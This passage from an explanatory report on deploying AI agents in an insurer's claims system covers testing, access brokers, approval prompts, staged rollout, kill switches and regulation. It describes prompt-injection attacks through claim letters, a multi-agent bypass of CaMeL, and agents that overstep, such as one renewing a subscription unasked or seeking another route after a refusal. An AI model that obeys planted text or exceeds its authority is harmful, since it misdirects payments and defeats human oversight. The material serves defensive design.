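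Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If the four final tests are independent, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 19%. The insurer should therefore not treat four passes as conclusive, especially when a result only just met its threshold.

### Repair, retest and record

After a repair, staff should retest the agent with new scenarios, because the repair may work only on the examples that prompted it. They should also repeat a sample of the tests the agent had already passed, because a repair can cause new errors. For example, a stricter interface might stop the false inspection records but also reject honest claims from garages that use an old form.

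Rerunning a test until it shows no failures, without fixing anything between runs, is a form of cheating, even if unintentional. If each scenario has a 5% chance of failing, a single test of 60 scenarios has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, but a team that runs it ten times has a 38% chance of at least one such result. The record should therefore include every run, not just the last.

The written launch decision should identify the exact model, prompt, tools, permissions and data sources tested, the attackers' budget, and the thresholds for passing. Someone who would answer for the losses, such as the head of claims, should sign it and note any objections from the testers. Launching after a failed test may sometimes be defensible, but a named person should have to write down why.

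If an incident interrupts the tests, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) recommends verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies note that it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

### Changes that require a retest

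A test result applies to one combination of model, prompt, tools, permissions and data. If any of these changes, the insurer has to decide which tests to repeat.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, or a switch to another model | Planted text, wrong payment and batch overload |
| New prompt | Planted text and wrong payment |
| New tool | The access list, then every scenario the tool could affect |
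| New permission | The access list, planted text and rollback |
| New data source | Planted text placed in that source, and wrong payment |

Saved attacks make some of these retests quicker. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. If the insurer switches to a cheaper model, replaying its saved attacks may reveal a problem within an hour. If it upgrades, the failure of those attacks is much weaker evidence that the new model is secure. In CAISI's earlier experiment, the upgraded model resisted old attacks much better than its predecessor, but testers then wrote new attacks that worked on it.

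Even a small change to the prompt needs testing because it can make an agent easier to attack. Zhang and colleagues found no successful attacks on Haiku 4.5 with the default prompt in their simulated bank, often because the agent put off unclear payments. After they added a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification, human experts attacked it successfully on nearly every task. An office manager might add a similar line to stop the agent from asking so many questions.

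Changes to the old system are also a reason to repeat the tests. A new batch schedule may make the query limit useless, and a patch to the claims database may break the restore procedure. Because a hosted model can change without notice, the insurer could also run 50 letters with known answers through it every week. This might reveal a change in the model's behavior, though it would not detect a small change in the failure rate.

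### Cost and shared testing

The experts in Zhang and colleagues' study cost about $139 an hour and submitted 2,894 attacks, at roughly $7 each. At that price, the insurer's 60 scenarios with 20 letters each would cost up to $8,300, and so would the retest. The actual cost would probably be higher because the testers would have to learn the claims system and send letters through the scanner. Automated attacks are cheaper to repeat. The largest expense may well be staff time on the mainframe, particularly for the overnight runs and rehearsals.

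A small organisation cannot do all this, and much of the work on the model itself would repeat what others have done. It can use public contests to rule out weak models, and run tests with CAISI's improved version of the AgentDojo framework, which is free. Small insurers that use the same claims software could also pool their attack letters and share the cost of a red team. Government testing may help eventually, but PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST's new programme, which keeps its test data secret from developers, will start with models that interpret images.

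Suppliers can test their own products, but buyers should check the test conditions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an outside test by Gray Swan with 85 recorded agent tasks, in which each attack had to succeed within one turn. Gray Swan had trained its attacker against Claude models, so another company's model may score well partly because the attacker had practised on different targets. The report advises caution when comparing models from different companies on this test. When choosing a testing company, a buyer can ask about the five criteria that NHI Mgmt Group attributes to OWASP: system coverage, customisation, governance, integration and transparency. NHI Mgmt Group's account draws on a security vendor's announcement, so the buyer should also check OWASP's own document.

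Even a firm that buys a finished agent should have testers attack its own version. The actuarial consultancy Milliman built an agent and had an outside company test it using OWASP's list of security risks for agents. The testers got past a guardrail.

The organisation has to do some of this work itself, because only it knows what its logins give access to and how large a loss it can bear, and only its staff can rehearse restoring its records. A small insurer with a week for testing should list the agent's access, run 300 past letters through it, try a few dozen planted test letters and practise one full restore. Even if the agent makes no errors on the 300 letters, the upper bound on its error rate is still 1%, twice the rate of the larger insurer's clerks, so a person should keep checking every payment.

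## Limiting what a deployed model can read and change

The insurer's agent is meant only to propose payments, but the shared service account lets it make them regardless of its instructions. The insurer needs controls between the model and the mainframe that still work when a letter misleads the model or the model makes its own mistake.

### One request, from letter to mainframe

Suppose a claims handler asks the agent to process a letter about a broken windscreen, and the agent proposes paying a garage £640.

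The harness first has to identify the agent it is running. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving every agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys, and rejecting any agent or key that is not on a register of approved ones. The insurer can then suspend the claims agent without taking down the website, and can tell from the log which actions the agent took. But an attacker who copies the key can pose as the agent, and a correctly identified agent can still do the wrong thing.

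OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) therefore recommends tying access to a task. When the handler starts the task, a credential service issues a token that records the handler, the agent and the purpose. The harness exchanges the token for a credential that works on one claim for perhaps ten minutes. The model never sees the credential, so planted text cannot make the model reveal it. A key of this kind would probably have expired before the PocketOS agent found it. Staff still need to be able both to end a task and to revoke its credential, because ending the task may leave the credential valid for a few more minutes, and revoking the credential does not stop work already under way.

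The access broker then checks the handler's rights on every request, because the handler may have changed teams since the last one. This prevents a junior clerk from using the agent to read a file the clerk could not otherwise open, but it does not protect against text planted in a letter that the handler is entitled to process. The check also depends on an accurate record of who may see which claim. If the mainframe has no such record, the insurer has to build one and keep it up to date.

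The broker offers three operations: read this claim, read its policy, and propose a payment on it. The claim number comes from the token, so the model cannot name another customer's claim. The garage's bank details come from the insurer's supplier records. *Trident* (2026) describes a security design for agents with a similar rule, under which an email can influence which approved supplier gets paid but cannot supply an account number. The model can still propose the wrong amount, and developers can remove these protections by adding a "run any query" operation for convenience. OpenAI warns that an update may add a write function to a read-only tool, so new functions should stay blocked until someone has reviewed them.

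The broker also needs to limit the value and rate of payments. *Trident* points out that a cap on each payment does not stop several payments that together exceed it, so the broker needs running totals for each claim, payee and day. The insurer handles about 480 letters per working day. If the average payment is £600, a normal day comes to £288,000, and a daily limit of £400,000 would leave some room while stopping a runaway agent. Honest claims after a storm would also reach the limit, and somebody would have to decide whether to raise it. None of these limits would stop a dishonest claimant who asks for a small, plausible sum.

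The handler then approves or rejects the proposal. OpenAI gives an example of an action that limits alone would miss. An agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and renews it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

Finally, the broker records who started the task, which agent acted, what it requested, who approved it and what happened. The Australian Signals Directorate advises keeping agents in isolated environments with no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews it. Logging alone does not prevent harmful actions, and an intruder who controls the broker could write false entries. The mainframe should therefore send its own log to a separate machine, where staff can compare it with the broker's.

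### Adding the controls to an old system

The mainframe itself supports almost none of this. The insurer can leave it largely unchanged and put the controls around it.

Limiting what the agent can read is easier than limiting what it can change. Every night, a program copies the fields the agent needs into an ordinary database, which can restrict access claim by claim. The agent reads only this copy, so its queries can't change the original records or slow the batch run. However, the copy may be a day old, so a claim that a handler settled by telephone this morning will still look unpaid. Another program therefore has to check the live record before any payment is made. The copy is also another set of medical details to protect, which is a good reason to leave out any field the agent doesn't need.

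For changes, the broker is a narrow interface in front of the mainframe. The insurer should try to give the broker its own mainframe account, since even one with coarse permissions would let the insurer tell the agent's entries from the website's. If that is impossible, the broker has to use the shared account, and the harness must never hold the password. Anyone who took over the broker would then have all of that account's rights, a danger that OpenAI's experience with Artifactory illustrates. The broker should therefore be a small, ordinary program with no AI model in it, and accept connections only from the harness.

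Approved proposals wait in a queue outside the mainframe. Before the batch run, another ordinary program checks that each claim is still open, the payee is on record and the policy covers the amount. It also looks for two payments to the same payee on the same claim. This check would catch an agent that resubmits a payment under a new reference, even if handlers approved both. The program enters the payments on the mainframe only after these checks.

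*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to agents that type commands. Its software holds back changes to files until it has checked them, but it checks network requests before they leave because they cannot be recalled. The insurer cannot recall the file it sends to the bank either. If the queue check crashes, the batch should run without the agent's payments, since paying a garage a day late is usually better than paying it twice. The checking program repeats some of the rules in the COBOL code and may get them wrong, so staff should first try it on past payments.

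These controls work only if the agent cannot bypass them. A firewall should let the agent's server reach only the broker, the nightly copy, the credential service and the model developer's interface. The mainframe should accept connections only from the broker, the queue program and the older programs that already need it. Staff should test these rules by trying to reach the mainframe from the agent's server.

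An appendix to the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance lists security prerequisites for using agents, many of which the insurer can meet this way. They include rate limits, credentials that expire when the job ends, and access limited to exact resources, operations and times. They also include checks that messages are unaltered and fresh, which would stop someone from replaying yesterday's payment request.

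A much harder prerequisite is that organisations should use only components that the owner "fully understands", including the processes they may trigger. Read literally, this would exclude an undocumented mainframe and probably the model too, since agents' decisions can be opaque, according to the same guidance. A more workable reading is that the insurer should fully understand every operation the broker offers. A programmer could trace three operations through the COBOL code by hand, but probably not thirty.

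### Separating reading from acting

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties that are dangerous in combination: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Meta says an agent should have at most two of them in one session until developers can reliably detect prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example through human approval.

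The insurer's agent has all three, so under this rule a handler has to approve its payments. The insurer could also split the work between two models. One would read the letter and have no tools, and the other would look up the claim and propose the payment without seeing the letter. Meta accepts that its rule does not cover agents' own mistakes. For example, an agent that reads only trusted text could satisfy the rule and still delete the claims file by mistake.

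CaMeL is a more elaborate design from 2025. One model sees only the handler's request and writes a short program. The program might, for example, find the amount and the garage's name in the letter, look up the policy, and propose the payment if the policy covers windscreens. A second model, which has no tools, reads the letter and fills in the amount and the name. Text planted in the letter cannot add a step, because the first model has already written the program. The software that runs the program also tracks which values came from the letter, and can refuse to use them for something like an account number. A claimant can still lie about the damage, or plant text that gets the second model to report £6,400 instead of £640.

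The separation can fail if one agent passes free text to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) planted an instruction in a database of job applicants that was processed by three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The coordinating agent included a summary of the data in its instructions to a third agent, which treated the planted text as part of those instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. In a larger test with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. None succeeded once the agents passed data through a separate channel. If the insurer's reading model sent a "brief summary" to the proposing agent, it could allow the same kind of attack.

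*Trident* gives the planning model information about the letter only through answers from a fixed list, and counts the bits those answers carry. Suppose the reading model may report one of eight types of claim, which takes three bits, and whether anyone was hurt, which takes one. With everything else held constant, a claimant's letter can then lead to at most 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16, courses of action. Any of the 16 may still be harmful, and realistic tasks need far more bits. The median run on *Trident*'s own benchmark used 19 to 26 bits, depending on the model, and 19 bits allow up to 2<sup>19</sup>, or more than 500,000, courses of action. The protection in those runs came from hiding the text, restricting what the agent could do, and human review, while the bit limits did not stop anything.

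### The cost in completed tasks

How much CaMeL hinders an agent depends largely on whether the model can plan the work before seeing the data. *Trident* measured this on AgentDojo, where most tasks allow such planning, and on its own benchmark, ReplanInject, where most do not. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used 60 tasks that all require an agent to change its plan as it works. Peters-Gill and colleagues used AssetOpsBench, in which several agents work together on industrial equipment data. The table shows results without an attack.

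| Benchmark | Model | Completed without CaMeL | Completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 42.3% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 46.4% |
| ReplanInject | GPT-4.1 | about 86% | 7.4% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% |
| AssetOpsBench | average of five models | not given | 21.6 points lower |
| AssetOpsBench | average of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | not given | 13.4 points lower |

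The loss on AssetOpsBench is smaller partly because the models are better at planning. But Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without any rules about where data may go, and such rules can prevent tasks from being completed. On ReplanInject, CaMeL with GPT-4.1 failed in 574 of 1,215 runs because its rules blocked a harmless action that depended on untrusted data. Loosening the rules would probably allow more tasks to be completed but remove some of the protection.

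Better models will not help much when the work to be done depends on what the letter says. Windscreen claims suit a fixed plan because they follow nearly the same steps every time. A solicitor's letter that raises three linked claims and asks for an interim payment doesn't suit one, so a person should handle it. Requests like "do what this email says" are the hardest, because no rule can reliably tell the sender's legitimate wishes from an attack.

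Some jobs can use a much simpler design. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an agent that only picks from a list of predefined actions and never sees their results. The insurer could sort its post this way. Instructions planted in a letter might send it to the wrong tray, but they could do nothing else.

Letting a person approve exceptions recovers much of the lost work. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES, a design that labels data by how far the organisation trusts it, completed 3.3% of attacked ReplanInject tasks. When a person could approve exceptions, it completed 75.2%, with about 1.5 approval requests per task. *Trident* completed 64.4% with slightly fewer requests. When the person rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, no attack succeeded against either design. When the person approved everything, 6.0% of attacks succeeded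 against FIDES and 3.4% against *Trident*. *Trident* costs $0.10 to $0.24 per task, compared with at most about $0.05 for an unprotected agent. For the insurer's 10,000 letters a month, that is $1,000 to $2,400, which is small next to the handlers' wages, and the handlers' attention is probably scarcer than the money.

### Whether people read approval prompts

Many people doubt that approval prompts work, because users who see too many start clicking "yes" out of habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding tool's permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most of those commands were probably safe, so this figure alone does not show that users are careless.

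Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is more worrying. Hyrax, a software blog, reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%, while an automatic classifier caught 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for automatic review at the time, so the result supported its case. But if the figures are right, fatigue is only part of the problem, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

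Approval prompts may be partly to blame because they often don't explain what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine even if the script deletes everything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common kind of prompt, a single line with the raw command, gives the least information. People seem to review a request more carefully when they can understand it. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, although some of those rejections may just reflect a preference for another approach.

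Showing people fewer prompts does not necessarily make them more careful either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the task required. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these excessive actions. Others first wrote their own rules, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but they approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. The study was small, and some of the excessive actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

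Claims handlers may well do better than these groups, since judging payments is their job and they can see the garage's invoice. The insurer earlier assumed that they miss a quarter of the bad proposals, and so estimated an expected loss of £375 a month from planted text. If they missed 86%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the loss would be about £1,300 a month. The insurer could probably accept that loss, but only because other controls keep each payment small. Human review would be far too weak a safeguard for an action that could destroy the claims file, even if reviewers missed only a quarter of the bad requests.

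A classifier can help because fatigue doesn't affect it. If it misses 11% of bad proposals and handlers independently miss a quarter of those, fewer than 3% get through. But the same disguise might fool both, so more could get through. OpenAI advises against relying only on such advisory checks for effects that must never happen automatically.

The insurer can also reserve human approval for the actions that need it, which include every payment but not policy lookups. Kim and colleagues' software tracks where data came from and asks a person only when it cannot show that an action is safe. Compared with a permissive sandbox that asked about every action it could not guarantee was safe, the software cut requests per completed task by a factor of 5.8 on office work and 22.5 on command-line tasks, but the agent's task completion rate was 8 to 10 percentage points lower. *Optimizing Agent Planning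 for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent designed around the same idea.

The approval screen should show the original letter, the invoice and the supplier's record, and highlight any value that came from the letter. For larger claims, handlers could enter their own figure before seeing the agent's. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide when approval is necessary. A rejection should end the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another way to do a task after a refusal, and that people under pressure may approve requests just to keep the work moving.

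### The insurer's permissions

The insurer splits its agent in two. One part, a model that reads the letter, reports the type of claim, the date, the amount and a garage from the supplier list. Any other text from the letter goes only to the handler's screen.

| | Reading model | Proposing agent | Claims handler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim letters | current letter only | no access | letters on assigned claims |
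| Claim and policy records | no access | current claim, from the nightly copy | assigned claims |
| Payments | no access | one open proposal per claim, up to £5,000 | approves or rejects |
| Bank details | no access | can only choose a payee on record | can request a change, which a second person checks |
| Changes to claims, batch jobs | no access | no access | existing rights |
| Logs | no access | no access | no access; internal audit reads them |

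Under the rule from the earlier tests, the broker still rejects a large proposal if the mainframe has no inspection record for it. Even without that rule, 20 dishonest claimants with one claim each could take at most £100,000 in a month, and only if every attack worked and handlers approved everything. This ceiling holds only if the broker has no serious flaw and the agent has no other route to the mainframe. It also excludes faults that affect honest claims. If handlers missed such a fault, it could use up the whole daily limit of £400,000, so the insurer should set that limit as close to a normal day's total as it can without constantly interrupting the work.

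## Widening access in stages and withdrawing it when needed

The insurer's permissions would let its agent propose payments on real claims, but the insurer can grant them in stages. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend phased deployment, in which operators widen an agent's access and autonomy when its results justify doing so and reduce them after failures. They leave the choice of stages to each organisation, and the insurer chooses five.

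### The insurer's five stages

In shadow mode, the agent processes real letters while claims handlers settle the claims as usual. The harness records the agent's proposals, but nobody acts on them, and handlers don't see them because the agent's figure might influence their own. In the earlier test on past letters, the agent and the clerks disagreed on 31 of 1,500. At that rate, a month of 10,000 letters would produce about 207 disagreements, which experienced handlers could review in about 35 hours at ten minutes each. If they found 13 mistakes by the agent, in line with the test, the upper bound on its rate of wrong payments would fall from 0.42% to about 0.21%.

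Shadow mode cannot test how the agent reacts to the effects of its own actions. The mainframe never records the agent's proposals, so the agent will not find them if it looks. Claimants also get no replies to learn from. Shadow mode gives the model real medical letters for the first time, so data could leak even though no money can move.

The agent then starts answering questions. A handler might ask whether a policy covers a burst pipe, and the agent would look it up in the nightly copy. If the handler relies on a wrong answer, it can still cost up to £5,000 per claim, the most a handler can pay on their own authority.

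After that, the agent drafts payments for handlers to approve. It starts with 5% of the letters, about 24 a day. These are all routine windscreen claims, which seldom contain medical details. A program picks the letters at random, because handlers would probably give the agent the easy ones. Good results on windscreen claims are little evidence that the agent will handle burst pipe claims well, so each new kind of claim also starts with a small share.

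The first change the agent may make without approval is to move an engineer's inspection to another day. The insurer had barred it from changing claim records because restoring the whole claims file was too uncertain. But the broker can save the old inspection date before each change, and staff can test restoring a single date 300 times in an afternoon. The change can't be reversed after five o'clock, when the engineers' firm receives the next day's schedule. With at most 100 changes a day and £90 per wasted visit, the insurer could lose up to £9,000 a day.

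In the last stage, the agent pays up to £20,000 a day in windscreen claims without a handler's approval. The queue holds each payment for one working day so that staff can cancel it, much as Railway now delays deletions. The figures in the table are invented.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Maximum loss | What staff watch | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Passes in the planted-text, wrong-payment and query-limit tests | No payments, but letters could leak | Disagreements with handlers, blocked requests | Any attempt to use a password nobody gave it |
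| Read-only answers | 10,000 letters in shadow mode, with the upper bound on wrong payments under 0.5% | £5,000 per answer a handler relies on | 50 checked answers a week | An answer from a record the handler may not see |
| Drafts a person approves | 300 checked answers with no serious error | £20,000 a day at first, £400,000 at full volume | Wrong proposals, and how many handlers miss | Four wrong proposals in 500 letters |
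| Small reversible changes | Three months of drafts without a step back, and 300 test reversals with no failure | £9,000 a day | Reversals, and changes outside the task | One failed reversal |
| Payments without approval | Six months of small changes without a step back, and a tested one-day hold | £20,000 a day | Payments cancelled during the hold | A wrong payee, or four wrong payments in a month |

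The daily limit on payments is much lower once handlers stop approving them, because one check fewer protects the money.

The thresholds for the events in the last column should account for random variation, or chance alone will keep moving the agent up and down. If the agent's true rate of wrong proposals is 0.13%, as in the test, it will make four or more in a month of 500 letters about once every 200 months. If an update raises the rate to 1%, a threshold of four will catch the problem in the first month about 74% of the time. A threshold of one would catch it sooner but would send a good agent back roughly every other month.

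The insurer may well decide never to enter the last stage. A limit of £20,000 a day allows about 31 windscreen payments, which a handler can approve in about two hours, at a cost of perhaps £50. If handlers catch three-quarters of the wrong payments, and the insurer would otherwise lose the full amount of each, their review saves about £20 a day at the error rate found in the test and £63 at its upper bound. Removing the review therefore gains almost nothing, even without counting the risk that someone plants text in a letter.

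### Running the agent after launch

The insurer should fix the versions of the model, prompt and harness it tested. When the developer releases a new model, the insurer can start it in shadow mode beside the old one. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends being able to return to a version known to behave well. An insurer can do that with its own prompt and harness, but not with a hosted model that the developer has withdrawn. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in mid-2026 after US officials told it to block access by foreign nationals. Anthropic has released newer models since, but a customer that had fixed its agent to Fable 5 would have lost the model. Keeping a second supplier's model in shadow mode would shorten such an interruption.

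Staff also need to notice when the agent does something unusual. *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* (Galletti, 2026) warns banks that an agent may take an unexpected action while pursuing its assigned goal. Such actions can be hard to spot in real time, and the problems compound if the agent keeps working. A program can act on some simple signs. For example, the broker could pause the agent if it proposes twice as many payments as usual in an hour, or if its stated reason for a request doesn't match the request. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests both kinds of check. It also suggests prioritizing the review of cases in which a person refused an action.

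Subtler faults need a person to check finished work. Suppose a fault makes a share *q* of payments wrong, payments total *D* a day, and a reviewer checks *m* of them at random each day. The chance that the day's sample contains a wrong payment is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup>, so the reviewer finds the fault after 1/(1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup>) days on average. By then the insurer has lost about

*qD* / (1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup>)

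When *q* is small, this is close to *D*/*m*. With the insurer's normal £288,000 a day and a sample of 20, a fault affecting 1% of payments costs about £15,800 before the reviewer finds it, and one affecting 0.1% costs about £14,500. The rarer fault takes longer to find but loses less each day. Doubling the sample roughly halves both figures. The daily limit still matters, because a fault that affects every payment costs a full day's total however many payments the reviewer checks. The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises a wrong payment on sight.

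### Switching it off

Many organisations could not stop an agent quickly. A Wolters Kluwer study, reported in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026), found most banks unprepared to stop or report a model that runs out of control. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance software, so it benefits from such findings.

The insurer should put the switch at the broker, because every request to the mainframe passes through it. When a supervisor uses the switch, the broker refuses the agent's requests, the credential service revokes the agent's credentials, and the queue program keeps the agent's approved payments out of that night's batch run. Staff then copy the logs before restarting anything. The agent handles about one letter a minute during an eight-hour day, so if staff take half an hour to find the switch, it will process about thirty more letters. Staff should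 practise using the switch, including during the batch run, and confirm afterwards that the old credentials no longer work.

The broker could also stop the agent every evening unless a supervisor renews its permission, so that the agent doesn't run when nobody is available to watch it. The Australian Signals Directorate calls for fail-safe defaults of this kind, and for systems that keep part of their function when something fails. For example, after a fault in its payment proposals, the agent might still answer questions about policies.

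Handlers then have to do the rest by hand. Suppose a handler settles 40 letters a day alone or 120 with the agent's drafts. The insurer receives 480 letters a day, so it needs twelve handlers without the agent and four with it. If it keeps only four, they fall behind by 320 letters a day when the agent is off, or 1,600 in a working week. They cannot clear that backlog when the agent returns, because new letters fill their day. The insurer should therefore keep enough trained people in other jobs that it can call back, and have them process a day's letters by hand about once a month.

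### When the old system has already passed errors on

Suppose an update on Monday makes the reading model mislabel some flood claims as storm claims, which have a different excess (the part of a loss that the customer pays). Staff notice on Wednesday morning. By then, 200 claims are wrong and two batch runs have sent payments to the bank. One program has also sent a list of losses to the reinsurer (the company that insures the insurer), and another has used the claims to set renewal prices and print letters to customers.

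Restoring Monday morning's claims file would undo the errors in the file, but it would also erase two days of correct work on other claims. It would not change anything at the bank or the reinsurer, or in the letters already in the post. It could also cause a larger loss than the original fault, because the restored file would show Monday's and Tuesday's payments as unpaid and the next batch run might send them again, at a cost of about £576,000.

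It is usually safer to leave the wrong entries in place and add new ones that cancel and replace them, as accountants do. Staff can find the 200 claims through the letters' reference numbers in the logs. They then have to send a correction to every system that received the error. Some old interfaces accept new records but not corrections, in which case somebody has to telephone the reinsurer. Any program that used the wrong claims to calculate something, such as a renewal price, has to run again.

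Aldasoro and colleagues make a similar point about payment and trading platforms, where complex software and supply chains can make disruptions hard to detect and unwind. Adding more agents would make this even harder. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, agents accept another agent's false output as true and build on it. If the insurer had a second agent answering customers' questions about their premiums, that agent might present a price as correct when it came from the first agent's mistake.

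Before letting the agent change any records, the insurer should list every system that receives them, when it receives them and how it accepts corrections. It should also rehearse one correction from start to finish. Holding the agent's entries back from other systems overnight would give staff time to find mistakes while only the insurer's own records are affected. But this delays customers' payments by a day, so it makes most sense in the first weeks of a new stage.

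### How fast to adopt

Official advice on the pace of adoption can seem contradictory. In May, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In July, Aldasoro and colleagues called swift adoption of frontier models "essential", though they were writing for the Bank for International Settlements and giving their own views, not the bank's.

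The May guidance mostly concerns agents that operate an organisation's systems, while Aldasoro and colleagues mostly want models to review code and fix vulnerabilities. The agencies that issued the May guidance, which belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, want that too. In June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) urged leaders to use AI to find vulnerabilities earlier and respond to incidents faster, and called unsupported legacy systems "strategic liabilities". GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026) reports that, even after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Australian agency still saw agents as a potentially powerful aid to defenders, but advised starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses.

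The effects of waiting also differ. If the insurer delays its claims agent by six months, it pays handlers' wages for six months longer, but if it delays a review of its code, any flaws stay unfixed while attackers get better tools.

Some conflict remains because a code reviewer can also be an agent. A model that reads a copy of the COBOL programs and lists suspected flaws cannot damage the claims system. One that also repairs the programs and installs the new versions could stop the nightly batch run, and few people would call that low-risk. Reading carries some risk too, because a payment program's source code could help an attacker if it leaked. The insurer can reconcile the two positions by starting the code review now, on an isolated copy, while people keep control of what goes live. The European Central Bank (ECB) takes a similar position in a letter to large banks, *Addressing AI-enabled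 cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026). It accepts AI tools for finding vulnerabilities if the bank first assesses their benefits and risks and keeps them under human oversight.

Banks and their supervisors also disagree about how to use scarce specialists. AFME, a lobby group for banks in Europe, asked the ECB to delay inspections and penetration tests, in which hired attackers try to break in, so that staff could work on the flaws AI finds. The ECB moved its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and said it would consider other changes case by case. Postponing the questionnaire seems sensible, but delaying penetration tests is harder to defend because they can show whether the repairs and controls work.

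### Who gets the strong models first

Aldasoro and colleagues support the aim of restricted-access programmes such as Project Glasswing, which is to give defenders strong models before attackers get them. They also give an economic reason for governments to help. When many institutions share the same code, a firm that finds a flaw in it gets only part of the benefit, so firms left to themselves will probably search too little. They suggest coordinated scanning and encouraging operators of critical financial infrastructure to help test new models before release.

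Early access to a model helps defenders only if they can repair flaws before attackers get a similar one. In mid-2026 the best open-weight models were about 17 to 30 weeks behind closed ones. In the earlier backlog calculation, a new flaw at the insurer waited about 79 weeks for repair. Even if the insurer had access to the restricted model, attackers could have a similar one long before the insurer's staff got to that flaw.

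Firms outside the programmes still benefit when suppliers inside them repair shared software, but they have to install each patch in a hurry and without advance notice. Nobody in the programmes will examine their private code either. Small institutions may have assumed that an attack on them would cost more than it was worth, but that is less likely to hold as attacks become cheaper. Beni Chugh writes that "no firm is too small" in the Financial Access Initiative's *Financial inclusion's efficiency is now exposure*.

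Access rules can also exclude people by nationality, as the order to block foreign nationals from Anthropic's models did. Legacy systems run payments and hospitals in many countries, and a flaw in shared software exists wherever that software is used. A rule based on nationality alone excludes defenders in friendly countries, though there is a reasonable case for keeping the most dangerous models from hostile states. Small insurers that use the same claims software could ask its supplier to apply for access for all of them, so that one organisation would need vetting instead of fifty.

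### Who approves each stage, and what the law requires

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to insurers as well as banks. It covers how they manage technology risks, test systems, handle and recover from incidents, and oversee technology suppliers. The law is technology-neutral, so it still applies when a firm gives a task to an agent. It also sets terms that firms should include in their supplier contracts, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*. A British insurer with an EU subsidiary would have to meet these duties there and follow British rules at home.

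The EU's three financial supervisory authorities (the ESAs) explained in July how DORA applies to frontier models. Their *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) asks national supervisors to make sure that each firm's management body, usually its board, is committed to dealing with the risks and clearly accountable. Firms should also review their limits on risk, including risk from their own use of these models. The insurer's table of stages would give its board a first set of such limits. The measures should match a firm's size and risks, so a small insurer wouldn't need all five stages. The ESAs' examples of good practice, such as keeping backups safe from whatever threatens the main system, are not additional requirements.

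The ECB sent its letter only to the large banks it supervises directly, which had to submit action plans by 31 October 2026. Buch reminds them that they remain fully accountable for risks from technology services they outsource, so a bank that buys a finished agent cannot pass that responsibility to the supplier.

American banks have less specific rules. In April, regulators issued guidance on managing model risk that excludes generative AI and agents. Under a footnote quoted in Cutover's *What SR 26-2 means for banks deploying agentic AI*, each bank chooses controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover through its own risk management and governance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, announced that the regulators would ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents.

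In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing these systems. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no enforceable requirements, though banks' existing legal obligations still apply. The framework suggests that banks name accountable executives and require approval at important points in a system's life. Examiners may judge a system by the possible consequences of failure and how much authority it has, not by how advanced it is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts (OCC, 2026).

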